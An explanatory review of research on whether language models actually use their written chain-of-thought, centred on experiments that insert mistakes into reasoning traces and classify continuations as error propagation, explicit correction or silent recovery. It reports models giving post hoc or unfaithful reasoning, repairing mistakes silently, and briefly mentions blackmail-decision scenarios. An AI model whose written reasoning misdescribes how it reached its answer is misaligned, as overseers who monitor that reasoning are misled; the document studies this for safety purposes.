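# Error Propagation in Human and Model Reasoning as Evidence of Whether Written Reasoning Is Used

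## What it means for an answer to depend on written reasoning

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a problem in arithmetic or logic, it usually writes intermediate steps before it states an answer, and researchers call those steps a chain of thought, or a trace. Developers train reasoning models to write long traces before answering, mostly by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs. The answer may not depend on the trace, even though the trace looks much like the working a person puts on paper. One way to test whether it does is to insert a mistake into the trace and see how the model continues.

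Error propagation occurs when later steps build on a mistake in written reasoning and lead to a wrong answer. Explicit correction occurs when the mistake is identified and repaired in the text, and the answer is right. Silent recovery occurs when the answer is right but the text contains no mention of the mistake. Psychologists have observed people in comparable situations, both after their own slips and after errors that an experimenter planted in their work.

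Much of the interest in whether models use their written reasoning comes from AI safety, where researchers hope to monitor models by reading that reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026) point out in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that such monitoring is informative only if the reasoning affects the output.

### Two routes from question to answer

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, the network runs once over all the text so far, in what is called a forward pass, and gives every possible next token a probability. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. By the time the model reaches its answer, its input includes the question and every step it has written since.

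*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) puts this as a product of probabilities. For a question q, steps s1 to sn and an answer a, the chance of getting that trace followed by that answer is

P(s1 | q) × P(s2 | q, s1) × … × P(sn | q, s1, …, sn−1) × P(a | q, s1, …, sn)

The last factor has all the steps in it, and it has q in it too. Nothing obliges the network to make use of both. In a causal diagram, where an arrow means that changing one thing would change the other, there are two routes:

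- question → trace → answer
- question → answer

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe the same two routes and separate them by mixing inputs. They add a hint to a question and collect the trace the model writes after seeing it. Pairing the hinted question with the trace written without the hint measures the hint's direct effect on the answer. Pairing the original question with the trace written after seeing the hint measures the effect that passes through the text.

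Within one forward pass of a transformer, the standard design for language models, information moves only upward through the layers. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, explain that a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only as a written token. A long enough chain of dependent operations therefore has to pass through the trace, but it may need to be very long. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, they calculate that one pass could hold at most 11,662 elementary operations in sequence. This upper bound doesn't measure what the network has learned to do, but it does suggest that a three-step word problem doesn't need written reasoning.

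For harder problems, *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that replacing the trace with text that ignores its content, such as filler tokens or a restatement of the question, lowers accuracy to a ceiling, which is roughly the best a model can do without the trace's content. On the most strictly sequential problems, accuracy drops to chance. There is also some evidence of how models use the written text. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes "iteration heads", parts of the network that retrieve interim results from the model's earlier tokens and carry them forward, so that the text works as an external memory.

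The same survey reports that extra tokens can help even when they are meaningless, because each one gives the model another forward pass. Deleting a trace therefore removes both its content and the additional computation. Replacing a correct step with a wrong one of about the same length changes the content but leaves the amount of computation nearly the same, which is a good reason to insert mistakes rather than only delete text.

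### Four causal structures

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, used a diagram with boxes for the instruction, the trace and the answer, and asked which arrows between them are present for a given model on a given task. To vary the instruction, they kept the question fixed and changed the wording around it, either by paraphrasing that wording or by adding a sentence that recommends a wrong answer.

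To test the arrow from trace to answer, they keep the instruction and swap the trace for a damaged one (random digits in mathematics, negated assertions in logic) or, where the dataset supplies it, a flawless one. To test the arrow from instruction to answer, they keep the trace and change the wording. An arrow counts as present if accuracy moves by a statistically significant amount. The two tests give four possible structures, here with the tasks on which GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, showed each:

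| Structure | Trace affects answer | Instruction affects answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | yes | no | GSM8K (school word problems), FOLIO (logic) |
| Common cause | no | yes | addition |
| Full connection | yes | yes | multiplication, ProofWriter and LogiQA (logic) |
| Isolation | no | no | none |

On GSM8K, scrambling the numbers in the trace lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, a fully correct trace raised it to 100%, and a misleading recommendation in the instruction had no effect. On addition, scrambling the trace lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, while the misleading recommendation lowered it to 22.8% with the trace unchanged. Bao and colleagues call the behaviour on GSM8K "reasoning" and the behaviour on addition "explaining", because on addition the trace only accompanies an answer that comes from elsewhere. Across four models and six tasks, full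 connection was the most common result, with 10 of 24 cases, while causal chain accounted for 4.

*Correlation or Causation*, a follow-up by Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), found the causal chain in 63% of cases for reasoning models, against 30% for ordinary ones. It also shows that the labels reflect the experiment at least as much as the model. GPT-4 on GSM8K was classified as a causal chain in the earlier paper but as isolation in the later one, where random traces lowered its accuracy only from 94.6% to 93.2% and the misleading wording had no effect.

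The name "isolation" is also misleading. The question never changes in these experiments, so an answer that resists both tests may come directly from the question. The tests are also yes-or-no, so they don't measure the size of an effect. LogiQA and multiplication are both labeled "full connection", but scrambling the trace lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 44.0% on LogiQA and from 45.4% to zero on multiplication.

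### The effect of one step

A measure with a size, for a single step, avoids some of this. Take a trace that led to some answer, and compare how probable that answer is with the correct step in place and with a wrong one substituted:

effect of a step = P(original answer | correct step) − P(original answer | wrong step)

The question and the earlier steps stay the same in both terms. An effect near 1 means that the answer depends on the step, and an effect near 0 suggests that it doesn't. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, use this difference and call steps with almost no effect "decorative". If a result appears twice in a trace, however, corrupting one copy may not change the answer. They therefore measure the difference again with the earlier steps corrupted as well, and average the sizes of the two effects. The second measurement may detect a step that affects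 the answer only when the earlier steps are corrupted.

The number also depends on what the model may write after the substitution. Zhao and colleagues ask for the final answer at once, which leaves no room for repair. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead uses forced continuation, where the experimenter cuts the trace off after the mistake and makes the model continue from there. Jia and Mu prefer this to asking for the answer in a separate turn, arguing that a new turn lets the model solve the problem afresh from the question. Forced continuation probably makes that less likely but can't rule it out, because the question is still in the input at every token.

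In a simple example, someone has 3 boxes of 12 pens, gives away 6 pens and shares the rest equally among 5 people. The correct trace is 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 6 = 30, then 30 ÷ 5 = 6. An experimenter changes the first line to 3 × 12 = 46, deletes everything after it and has the model continue. If the error carries through, the next lines are 46 − 6 = 40 and 40 ÷ 5 = 8.

Suppose the experimenter samples 100 continuations of each version (the counts are invented). After the correct step, 92 reach 6. After the wrong step, 30 reach 6, 58 reach 8 and 12 reach another answer. The effect of the step is 0.92 − 0.30 = 0.62.

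So the step matters, but we can't tell how from the effect of 0.62 alone. If the 70 wrong answers had been scattered over 2, 5, 11, 14 and so on, the effect would be the same, and the most likely explanation would be that an odd line had disrupted the continuation, as gibberish might. An answer of 8 is much harder to get by accident. The model gets 8 if it takes the 46, subtracts 6 and divides by 5, and the experimenter could have predicted that answer before running anything.

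A model can also get 8 without using the inserted mistake. If it adds the 6 pens instead of subtracting them, it gets 42 ÷ 5 = 8.4 and might round. The share of 8s among continuations of the correct step should therefore be subtracted. If 1 of those 100 ends in 8, the shift towards the predicted value is 0.58 − 0.01 = 0.57. Varying the mistake provides a further check. Writing 41 should lead to 7, and writing 56 should lead to 10. If the answers change with the inserted number in this way, general disruption is no longer a plausible explanation.

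The mistake must also change the answer if it is carried forward. If the mistake is 3 × 12 = 37, carrying it forward leaves 31 pens for 5 people, which is still 6 each with one left over. A model that followed the mistake exactly would answer 6, and a careless scorer would wrongly record that it had recovered from the mistake. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, checked their inserted errors by hand for this reason, and some of those errors changed a number by only 1.

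### Sorting the continuations

The 58 continuations that end in 8 are cases of error propagation. Classifying the 30 that end in 6 requires reading them. If the text notes that 3 × 12 is really 36 and continues from there, it counts as explicit correction. If it reaches 6 without mentioning a mistake, it counts as silent recovery. A silent recovery might continue with 36 − 6 = 30, or it might include 46 − 6 = 40 and still end in 6, which contradicts its own working.

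Jia and Mu call silent recovery "silent bypass", and Yee and colleagues call it "unfaithful recovery". *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) uses "restoration error" for cases where a model silently corrects its own mistake, rather than one an experimenter introduced.

The remaining 12 continuations reach neither 6 nor 8. Jia and Mu's basic rule classifies wrong answers as error propagation, which would raise the count for the pens from 58 to 70. They concede that in borderline cases it can be doubtful whether the inserted step caused the wrong answer. In support of the rule, they show that words peculiar to the inserted step reappear more often in continuations that go wrong than in those that silently recover. This is useful evidence for their multiple-choice tasks, where a carried error often doesn't predict a particular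 number, but it is weaker evidence than an answer of 8 is for the pens.

Silent recovery is hard to tell from explicit correction. Jia and Mu had a language model sort 15,336 continuations that had not ended in error propagation, using four differently worded sets of instructions. The share labelled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators, working from a single definition on a sample of 500, agreed on 97.4% of cases, and none of their disagreements was about error propagation. So the categories are usable and the share of wrong answers is fairly reliable, but a published split between silent and explicit recoveries means little without the instructions used to sort them.

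### Affecting the answer, implying it, describing its source

The pens test checks whether the trace affects the answer. If it does, the trace is causally used. Two further claims each need their own evidence: that the answer follows from the trace's content, and that the trace describes the computation inside the network.

Bao and colleagues show that a model's trace and its answer can disagree. When GPT-3.5-Turbo added six-digit numbers, 64.8% of its responses had wrong working and a right answer. On three-digit multiplication, 44.0% of responses had correct working and a wrong answer. Yet multiplication was also the task on which scrambling the trace reduced accuracy to zero, so the answer depended heavily on the text even though it often differed from the answer the text implied.

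A trace is faithful if it correctly describes the computation behind the answer. Zaman and Srivastava take this definition from Jacovi and Goldberg, who spoke of alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. Faithfulness is a stronger property than causal use. The network might get 36 from something like a memorised table, by adding 30 and 6, or by a process that nobody would recognise as multiplication. The line "3 × 12 = 36" is the same in each case, and the next step may depend on it. If an inserted 46 leads to an 8 in the continuation, this shows that the continuation used the inserted number, but it doesn't show how the network had produced 36.

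*Ceiling of a Task* makes the same separation in theory. It proves that some problems need the content of a trace, but its proofs don't require the trace to be faithful, or even readable by a human. Jia and Mu likewise claim only to have tested whether the trace affects the answer.

A trace can also be incomplete without being unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a network's computation is spread over many parts working at once, and that any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. A trace that omits how the model multiplied is incomplete, whereas one that describes a different method from the one the network used is unfaithful.

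The word "faithful" can mislead readers of this literature. Yee and colleagues call a trace faithful if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion, which is why they describe explicit corrections as "faithful recoveries". This definition tests whether the answer follows from the text, but a valid argument can still misdescribe how the network reached the answer.

### Working on paper and thinking aloud

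People use written steps in a way that resembles the route through the trace. Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when someone takes a physical action, such as writing a list, to reduce the mental demands of a task. *Offloading items from memory* describes how this gets around the limits of working memory, the small store that holds information during a task. *Understanding working memory as a facilitator of math problem‐solving* predicts that people doing arithmetic will be more accurate on later steps if they write down correct intermediate steps. The same reasoning suggests that people who rely on a wrong written step will carry its error into the steps that follow.

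Thinking aloud is a different activity, and *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) gives the classic account of it. On this account, a person who talks while solving a problem reports part of what is then in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four items. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might at various points hold the 7, the carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and finally 765, and could say any of these out loud. Someone adding 3 and 4 just retrieves 7 and has no intermediate steps to report.

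Ericsson and Simon argue that once practice makes a skill automatic, its intermediate products no longer pass through short-term memory, so the person can't report them. An honest report may therefore omit most of what produced the answer, which is close to what Zaman and Srivastava mean by incompleteness. Asking people to explain themselves makes the problem worse, because they then look for information they weren't attending to. On Ericsson and Simon's account, thinking aloud without explaining may slow people a little but doesn't change the course of their thinking.

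A reasoning trace reads like a person thinking aloud, but the model also takes the words back in as input, much as a person rereads figures written on a page. Bao and colleagues treat a causal chain from instruction to steps to answer as the way rational people solve complex problems. They base this on earlier psychology and ran their own interventions only on models, so the human side of the comparison is an assumption that needs its own test.

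If someone inserts a mistake into a person's written reasoning by changing 36 to 46, the person may remember having written 36. A model that starts from the edited text has no record of the earlier version. If 36 appears nowhere else in the input, the model can recover it only by working it out again.

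## The view that inserted mistakes measure how far a trace is used

The most direct reading of an experiment like the one with the pens is that the model was using the trace if a wrong step changes the answer, and that if the answer stays the same, the model to that extent reached it some other way and wrote the trace around it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) states, almost as a rule, that a step was probably not on the causal path if altering it leaves the answer unchanged. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly advises treating a trace as weak evidence about the computation if such changes hardly affect the answer.

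The case for this view starts with the fact that reading a trace can't show whether the model used it. We'd expect sound working followed by a matching answer whether the answer came from the working or the model could have answered at once and wrote the working anyway. An inserted mistake makes the two routes lead to different answers. The question about the pens still leads to 6, but the trace now leads to 8, and the model can give either answer or a different one. Because the experimenter chose the mistake, the difficulty of the question can't have caused both the mistake and the wrong answer, as it might when a model makes a mistake on its own.

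### Cutting the trace short

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* set the pattern for these experiments in 2023. Tamera Lanham and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, wanted to know how much reasoning is post hoc, meaning written after the model has settled on a conclusion. They sampled 100 traces per question from a dialogue model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Most traces had three to six sentences. After each trace, they asked the model in a new turn for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability of each option letter.

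In their simpler test, early answering, the team asked the model for its answer with none of the trace, then with only the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on. If the model already gives its eventual answer after one sentence out of five, the other four didn't change it. The team plotted how often the early answer matched the final one against the share of the trace kept, and used the area above the curve as a single score. This score is roughly the average share of early answers that differ from the final one, so 0 would mean that the trace never changed the answer.

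The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On AQuA, the answer seldom settled before the last two sentences of the trace.

Researchers still use early answering. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they started near chance and improved as the trace went on. Another language model read the partial traces and judged whether they had reached an answer. On MMLU-Redux, its judgments lagged well behind the forced answers, so the text did not yet seem to have reached an answer where the model could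 already have given one.

With early answering, though, when the short trace and the full trace give the same answer, the model may have ignored the rest of the text, or it may have used that text, which supported the same answer. An inserted mistake makes these cases easier to tell apart because the text no longer supports that answer.

### Writing a mistake into the trace

The mistake test of Lanham's team has five steps:

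1. Pick one sentence of a trace that the model has written.
2. Have a second model rewrite the sentence with a mistake in it. This was a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant. Its prompt contained three examples, one of which turns the price of a cricket bat from 54 rupees into 45 and the price of two bats from 108 into 80.
3. Delete the original sentence and everything after it, and put the mistaken sentence in its place.
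4. Have the first model continue the trace from there.
5. Ask for the answer in a new turn, and compare it with the original answer.

In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population (24% of 30%) own at least four. The second model changed 24% to 20%. The first model then calculated 20% of 30% as 6%, but 6% was not an option, and it chose 4.67%.

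The paper describes this as choosing the closest option, but 7.2% is closer to 6% than 4.67% is. A model that carried the mistake forward and then picked the closest option would have given the original answer, and the experiment would have counted the mistake as having no effect. Multiple-choice questions can therefore hide error propagation, and so can inserted sentences that aren't actually wrong. The team judged at least 80% of its inserted mistakes plausible, so up to 20% may not have been.

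The table gives the area above the curve for both tests, along with the model's accuracy.

| Question set | Trace cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
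| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The two tests rank the question sets in nearly the same order, which is some evidence that they measure the same thing. The results also indicate that a trace can affect the answer without improving it. Writing a trace improved accuracy on LogiQA by only one point, yet LogiQA ranks second in both columns. On HellaSwag, the traces changed the model's answers even though they made it less accurate.

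However, the figures for inserted mistakes are probably too high. The model writes a new ending after the mistake, sampled with some randomness, and two endings can lead to different answers even without a mistake. This can be corrected by also sampling continuations from the correct sentence and subtracting how often their answers change, as with the pens. The paper reports how often two independent traces agree, but for a different test, and doesn't use that rate to correct the areas in the table. On AQuA, where the model was right only 43% of the time, its answers may well have varied a good deal between traces.

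The team also ruled out two other explanations of why traces help. Replacing the trace with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the extra computation wasn't enough by itself. Rewording the trace made little difference, so the gains didn't come from information encoded in the exact wording. They most likely came from the trace's content, which is what an inserted mistake changes.

### Larger models

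The same paper is well known for its finding that larger models produce less faithful reasoning. To save computation, the team tested this only by comparing answers with and without a trace in a series of models of different sizes, and didn't use the mistake test. A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight question sets. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, traces changed the answer less often in larger models and on easier sums.

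Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models. They noticed that a model which always picks option A will give the same answer with and without a trace, although it isn't reasoning in either case. So they shuffled the options, measured how often each model stuck to the same letter, and divided by that:

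adjusted score = share of answers unchanged by the trace ÷ share of letters unchanged by shuffling

The adjustment removed much of the apparent unfaithfulness of small, weak models. In the Llama 2 family, larger models still scored as less faithful with or without it. But the adjusted score rose with accuracy (R² = 0.74, against 0.025 before the adjustment), and the team doubts that it measures faithfulness.

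A capable model will usually reach the same answer as a correct trace, whether or not it uses the trace. This is mostly a problem for comparing answers with and without a trace, and less of a problem for inserted mistakes. However, the finding about size doesn't come from inserted mistakes, so it shouldn't count as evidence from them.

### Changing one number

Earlier in 2023, Leo Gao had run a simpler test on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Gao took traces that had led to correct answers on GSM8K, changed one randomly chosen number in each by at most 3, deleted everything after it and had the model write the rest again. A model that strictly followed its text should nearly always get the answer wrong. In samples of 100, GPT-4 still answered correctly 68% of the time and GPT-3.5 33% of the time. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4, the stronger model, relied on the number in 32% of cases, about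 half as often as GPT-3.5, which did so in 67%.

Gao also tested problems that GPT-4 solved with a trace but got wrong when it had to answer at once. It recovered 65% of the time on these too. This counts against the view that the trace is decoration, because GPT-4 needed to write something to solve these problems and so can't simply have had the answer from the start. It probably ignored the wrong number and worked out the rest in the new text. Recovering from one wrong number doesn't show that GPT-4 could do without the written reasoning.

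It also matters which number changes. The model can correct an altered 12 in "3 boxes of 12 pens" by copying the figure from the question again, but to correct an altered 36 it has to redo the multiplication. Gao's random choice mixes the two kinds, and the altered figure in the television example came from the question. Recovering from a miscopied figure is weak evidence of whether the model uses the results of its own calculations.

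Gao's other analysis used Shapley values because changing one copy of a repeated value may have no effect. Shapley values come from game theory and divide a joint result among its contributors. Each contributor gets the difference it makes when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. Suppose a model reads three copies of a number and goes with the majority. A copy makes a difference only if it joins second, which happens in a third of the orders, so each copy gets 1/3.

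Gao applied this to the numbers in a sample trace, blanking them out in different combinations and measuring how the probability of each later number changed. In GPT-4, for instance, a 3 depended heavily on the "23 − 20" just before it. The credit spread more evenly over earlier numbers in stronger models. The average entropy, a measure of spread, was 0.80 nats for an early GPT-3 model, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4, equivalent to even splits over about 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 numbers. If the pattern holds beyond this one sample, changing a single number underestimates use most in the strongest models, and some of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 comes from the method.

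*post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* concludes from the experiments by Gao and Lanham's team that the answer doesn't depend on the trace alone. The evidence supports this modest conclusion.

### What later work changed

Newer models have long since replaced all of these 2023 models. Researchers have since applied the test to reasoning models, scored single steps, and begun to question whether inserting a mistake the model did not write is a fair test.

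Zhao and colleagues, who slightly shift the numbers in a step as Gao did, measured the effect of single steps in models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, more than 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps had almost no effect on the answer (a score of 0.005 or less), as did nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's. They then deleted steps and had the model answer from the rest. Accuracy largely held up without the lower-scoring half of the steps, but fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring ones.

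This is probably the best evidence that some steps are decorative, but it doesn't rule out that the model used those steps to write later ones. If an early step works out 36 and a later one starts from 36, deleting the early step afterward may leave the answer unchanged, even if the model needed it to write the later one.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) object more generally to editing traces by hand. In scenarios where a model decides whether to blackmail someone, sentences the team wrote or took from elsewhere had small and unstable effects, while replacements sampled from the model itself at the same point in the trace had larger ones. So when an inserted sentence has no effect, the reason may be that it doesn't fit the text.

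### Solving the question afresh

Jia and Mu raise a more basic objection to asking for the answer in a separate turn, as Lanham's team did. If the model solves the question from scratch at that point, a surviving answer shows that it can do so, but not that it didn't need the trace the first time. The results are consistent with this objection, since answers survived most often on ARC Easy, where the model was right 96% of the time without any trace.

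Reasoning models have a similar boundary between the trace and the reply they write after it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted mistakes into traces. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, their owner uses 3 for breakfast and 4 for baking, and she sells the rest at $2 each. The inserted mistake was 3 + 4 = 6. The trace continued with 10 eggs left over and ended at $20, but the reply redid the whole calculation with 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct $18. Across three DeepSeek-R1 models, 55% to 78% of the GSM8K problems ended with a wrong trace and a right reply. An experimenter who scores the reply in such a run will conclude that the mistake had no effect, while one who scores the end of the trace will count it as error propagation.

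Forced continuation helps if the experimenter takes the answer from the continued trace and leaves out the extra turn. Without that turn, nothing prompts the model to look at the problem again, and each new line that builds on the mistake makes the wrong answer more likely. Lanham's team used forced continuation for the rest of the trace, so the objection applies only to their last step.

The model can still see the question, and Jia and Mu found that forced continuation usually led to silent recovery on school word problems. Writing new text also lets the model solve over several lines what it couldn't have solved at once, as GPT-4 presumably did in Gao's 65%.

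One possible control is to find out what the model can do with the question alone. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, argues that surviving a damaged trace means nothing unless

accuracy with the trace − accuracy from the question alone

is clearly above zero. Qwen 2.5-3B passes easily on GSM8K, with 97% against 6%. But its results also show that the control isn't enough. Garcia gave the model complete traces and asked for the answer. Errors in the first or middle third made no difference, while errors in the last third brought accuracy down to 21%. When Garcia took out the closing line that states the answer, errors in the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer. This matters less where the model writes its own ending after the mistake, since the closing line then depends on what the mistake did to the steps before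 it. The copying also fades with size: a model with 32 billion parameters followed a wrong closing line only 1% of the time.

A stricter control is to hide the question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives the ideal in terms of information theory:

I(question; answer | trace) ≈ 0

In words, someone who already has the trace would learn almost nothing about the answer from seeing the question. If the model can see the question, its recoveries can't show whether this is true. Phan and colleagues hid the question and left only the damaged trace, and models still recovered. They also found recoveries on new, non-public problems, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

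Even when the question is hidden, the trace can still reveal the problem. In the egg example, the trace repeats all the quantities, so the model could still add 3 and 4 itself. It seems to have taken the quantities from the trace but rejected the sum. A test based only on whether the answer changed would count this trace as unused, even though it was the only source of the numbers in the input.

### The prediction for people

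If the direct reading is right about models, it should also apply to people who work on paper. Suppose an experimenter changes the 36 on the page to 46 while someone is partway through the pens problem. A person who relies on the page should write 40 next and end with 8 pens each, while a person who keeps the running total in their head should still end with 6. Planted errors should also affect the final answer more often in long calculations, where few people can remember all the interim results.

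Some people will stop, cross out the 46 and write 36 above it. They also end with 6, so on the direct reading they count as people who didn't need the page, even though they could only have found the error by reading it.

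## The view that correcting a mistake is compatible with using the trace

A model, too, may get the right answer because it read the inserted mistake and corrected it. Jia and Mu take any recovery as a sign that the written reasoning did not determine the answer. The opposing view is that a model that reads every line before writing the next is the most likely to notice an error such as 3 × 12 = 46. If so, the models that use their traces most carefully get the lowest scores on the test.

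Part of the disagreement is about what counts as use. A mistake that the model catches doesn't change the answer, so by the strict definition of causal use, the model didn't use that step. But the model might have answered incorrectly if it had overlooked the mistake, and on this view, that potential effect on the answer is the dependence worth measuring.

### One rate, two explanations

Let u be the share of cases in which the answer depends on the step, meaning that the model would go wrong if it overlooked the mistake. Let d be the chance that the model catches the mistake in those cases. The mistake reaches the answer only when the model needs the step and misses the mistake:

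rate of error propagation = u(1 − d)

Suppose that 4% of continuations end in error propagation. A model that always needs the step and catches 96% of the mistakes will produce this rate, since 1 × (1 − 0.96) = 0.04. A model that needs the step in 4% of cases and never catches a mistake will produce the same rate, since 0.04 × (1 − 0) = 0.04. Any frequency of need u between 4% and 100% also fits, given a suitable detection rate d.

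Since d can't be negative, the rate of error propagation can't be higher than u, so it sets a minimum for how often the model uses the step. If 90% of mistakes reach the answer, the model uses the step in at least 90% of cases. If 4% do, the rate of use could be anything from 4% to 100%. The test is therefore much more informative about use when mistakes often propagate than when they rarely do.

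In Gao's comparison, GPT-4 went wrong after 32% of the altered numbers and GPT-3.5 after 67%. Both rates are consistent with u = 1 if GPT-4 caught 68% of the mistakes and GPT-3.5 caught 33%. A stronger model probably does catch more mistakes, so we can't tell from these rates which model relied more on its trace.

The formula assumes that the model repairs every mistake it catches and that the inserted mistake causes all the wrong answers. It still applies if the model checks important steps more carefully than unimportant ones, because d covers only the cases where the answer depends on the step.

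An explicit correction is good evidence that the model read the mistaken step, but weaker evidence that it needed the step. If the text says that 3 × 12 is really 36, the model must have read the line that gave 46. But it might have reached 6 without that line, just as people notice misprints in sentences they didn't need to read.

### Extra measurements

One way to separate u from d is to make the mistake harder to catch while keeping the step the same. This lowers d, so the rate of error propagation rises towards u. In the pens example, an experimenter could write 41 in some runs, which leads to 7 pens each, and 136 in others, which leads to 26. If 136 leads to 26 in 4% of runs but 41 leads to 7 in 60% (these figures are also invented), then the model uses the line in at least 60% of cases and usually catches the larger mistake. If both rates stay at 4%, low use becomes more plausible,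 though the model might be good at catching both mistakes.

Phan and colleagues hid the question, which made the model depend on the trace. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model still gave a right answer after a wrong trace on 67% of GSM8K problems, compared with 74% when it could see the question. With the question hidden, the trace was the model's only source for the quantities, so u for the trace as a whole must have been close to 1, and these recoveries were most likely catches.

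A third option is to measure detection separately, by giving a model a finished trace and asking where the first mistake is. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did this with an existing set of faulty traces. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, located 90% of the mistakes in multistep arithmetic but 53% in word sorting. GPT-4, which isn't a reasoning model, located 44% in arithmetic and 35% in word sorting.

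A model that can find a mistake when asked may still miss it while writing. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The models could usually tell that a passage of reasoning was about a different question. When their own trace began with such a passage, they often just continued it. So the detection rate from a separate test is a poor estimate of d.

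Models often repair a trace by restoring the content of a deleted sentence a few lines later, which makes the sentence look unimportant. To address this, Macar and colleagues resampled the trace repeatedly until the content stopped coming back, and measured the effect on the answer only in runs where it stayed absent. In the blackmail scenarios, simple resampling had given all kinds of sentence roughly the same importance, but with the stricter measure, the sentences that formed a plan stood out. This method stops repairs from hiding the effect of a step, though it is an imperfect estimate of u because runs in which an idea never returns may be unusual in other ways.

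### Small, large and repeated mistakes

Yee and colleagues ran several comparisons of this sort in 2024 on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all long since replaced. They used word problems from the MultiArith, ASDiv, SVAMP and GSM8K datasets. For each model and dataset, they drew 300 problems that the model had solved with valid reasoning, altered a number in each trace and used forced continuation. They checked the changes by hand and removed those that wouldn't affect the answer, which left between 196 and 295 cases per condition. The models always picked the most probable next token, so few of the wrong answers should be due to chance.

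Three annotators sorted every recovery into one of five types. The team called a recovery "faithful" if the model named the mistake, redid the calculation, or put the right value straight after the wrong one, and "unfaithful" if it wrote something incoherent or reached the right answer with no sign of how. "Faithful" recoveries therefore include traces that give the right number without saying that the earlier one was wrong.

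In the first experiment, the team added either 1 or 101 to the same numbers. These are the results on GSM8K, as shares of all responses:

| Model | Amount added | Right answer | Repair visible in the text | No repair visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 98% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 68% | 3% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 32% | 3% | 29% |
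| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 79% | 7% | 72% |

Llama went wrong after 21% of the large mistakes. Taken alone, this would suggest that it needed about a fifth of these steps. But it went wrong after 68% of the small ones, in the same places, so it must have needed about two thirds of them or more. If u is the same in both conditions, it cancels out:

(1 − d for large mistakes) ÷ (1 − d for small mistakes) = 21 ÷ 68 ≈ 0.3

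Llama was therefore about 0.3 times as likely to miss a large mistake as a small one, whatever the value of u.

The last column matters even more for the argument, because it shows that Llama's recoveries with no visible repair rose from 29% to 72% when the mistake was larger. A model that ignored the altered number would do equally well whatever the number was, so ignoring it might explain the 29% but can't explain the additional 43 points.

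Some of the wrong answers may come from disruption, since the team didn't check whether each one followed from the mistake. In one problem, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day and 4 yogurts cost $5. Thirty days take 60 yogurts, or 15 sets of 4, which cost $75. The team changed the 15 to 16, which would lead to $80. The model continued the number as 16.5 and answered $82.50, so it built on the mistake but in a way that would have been hard to predict.

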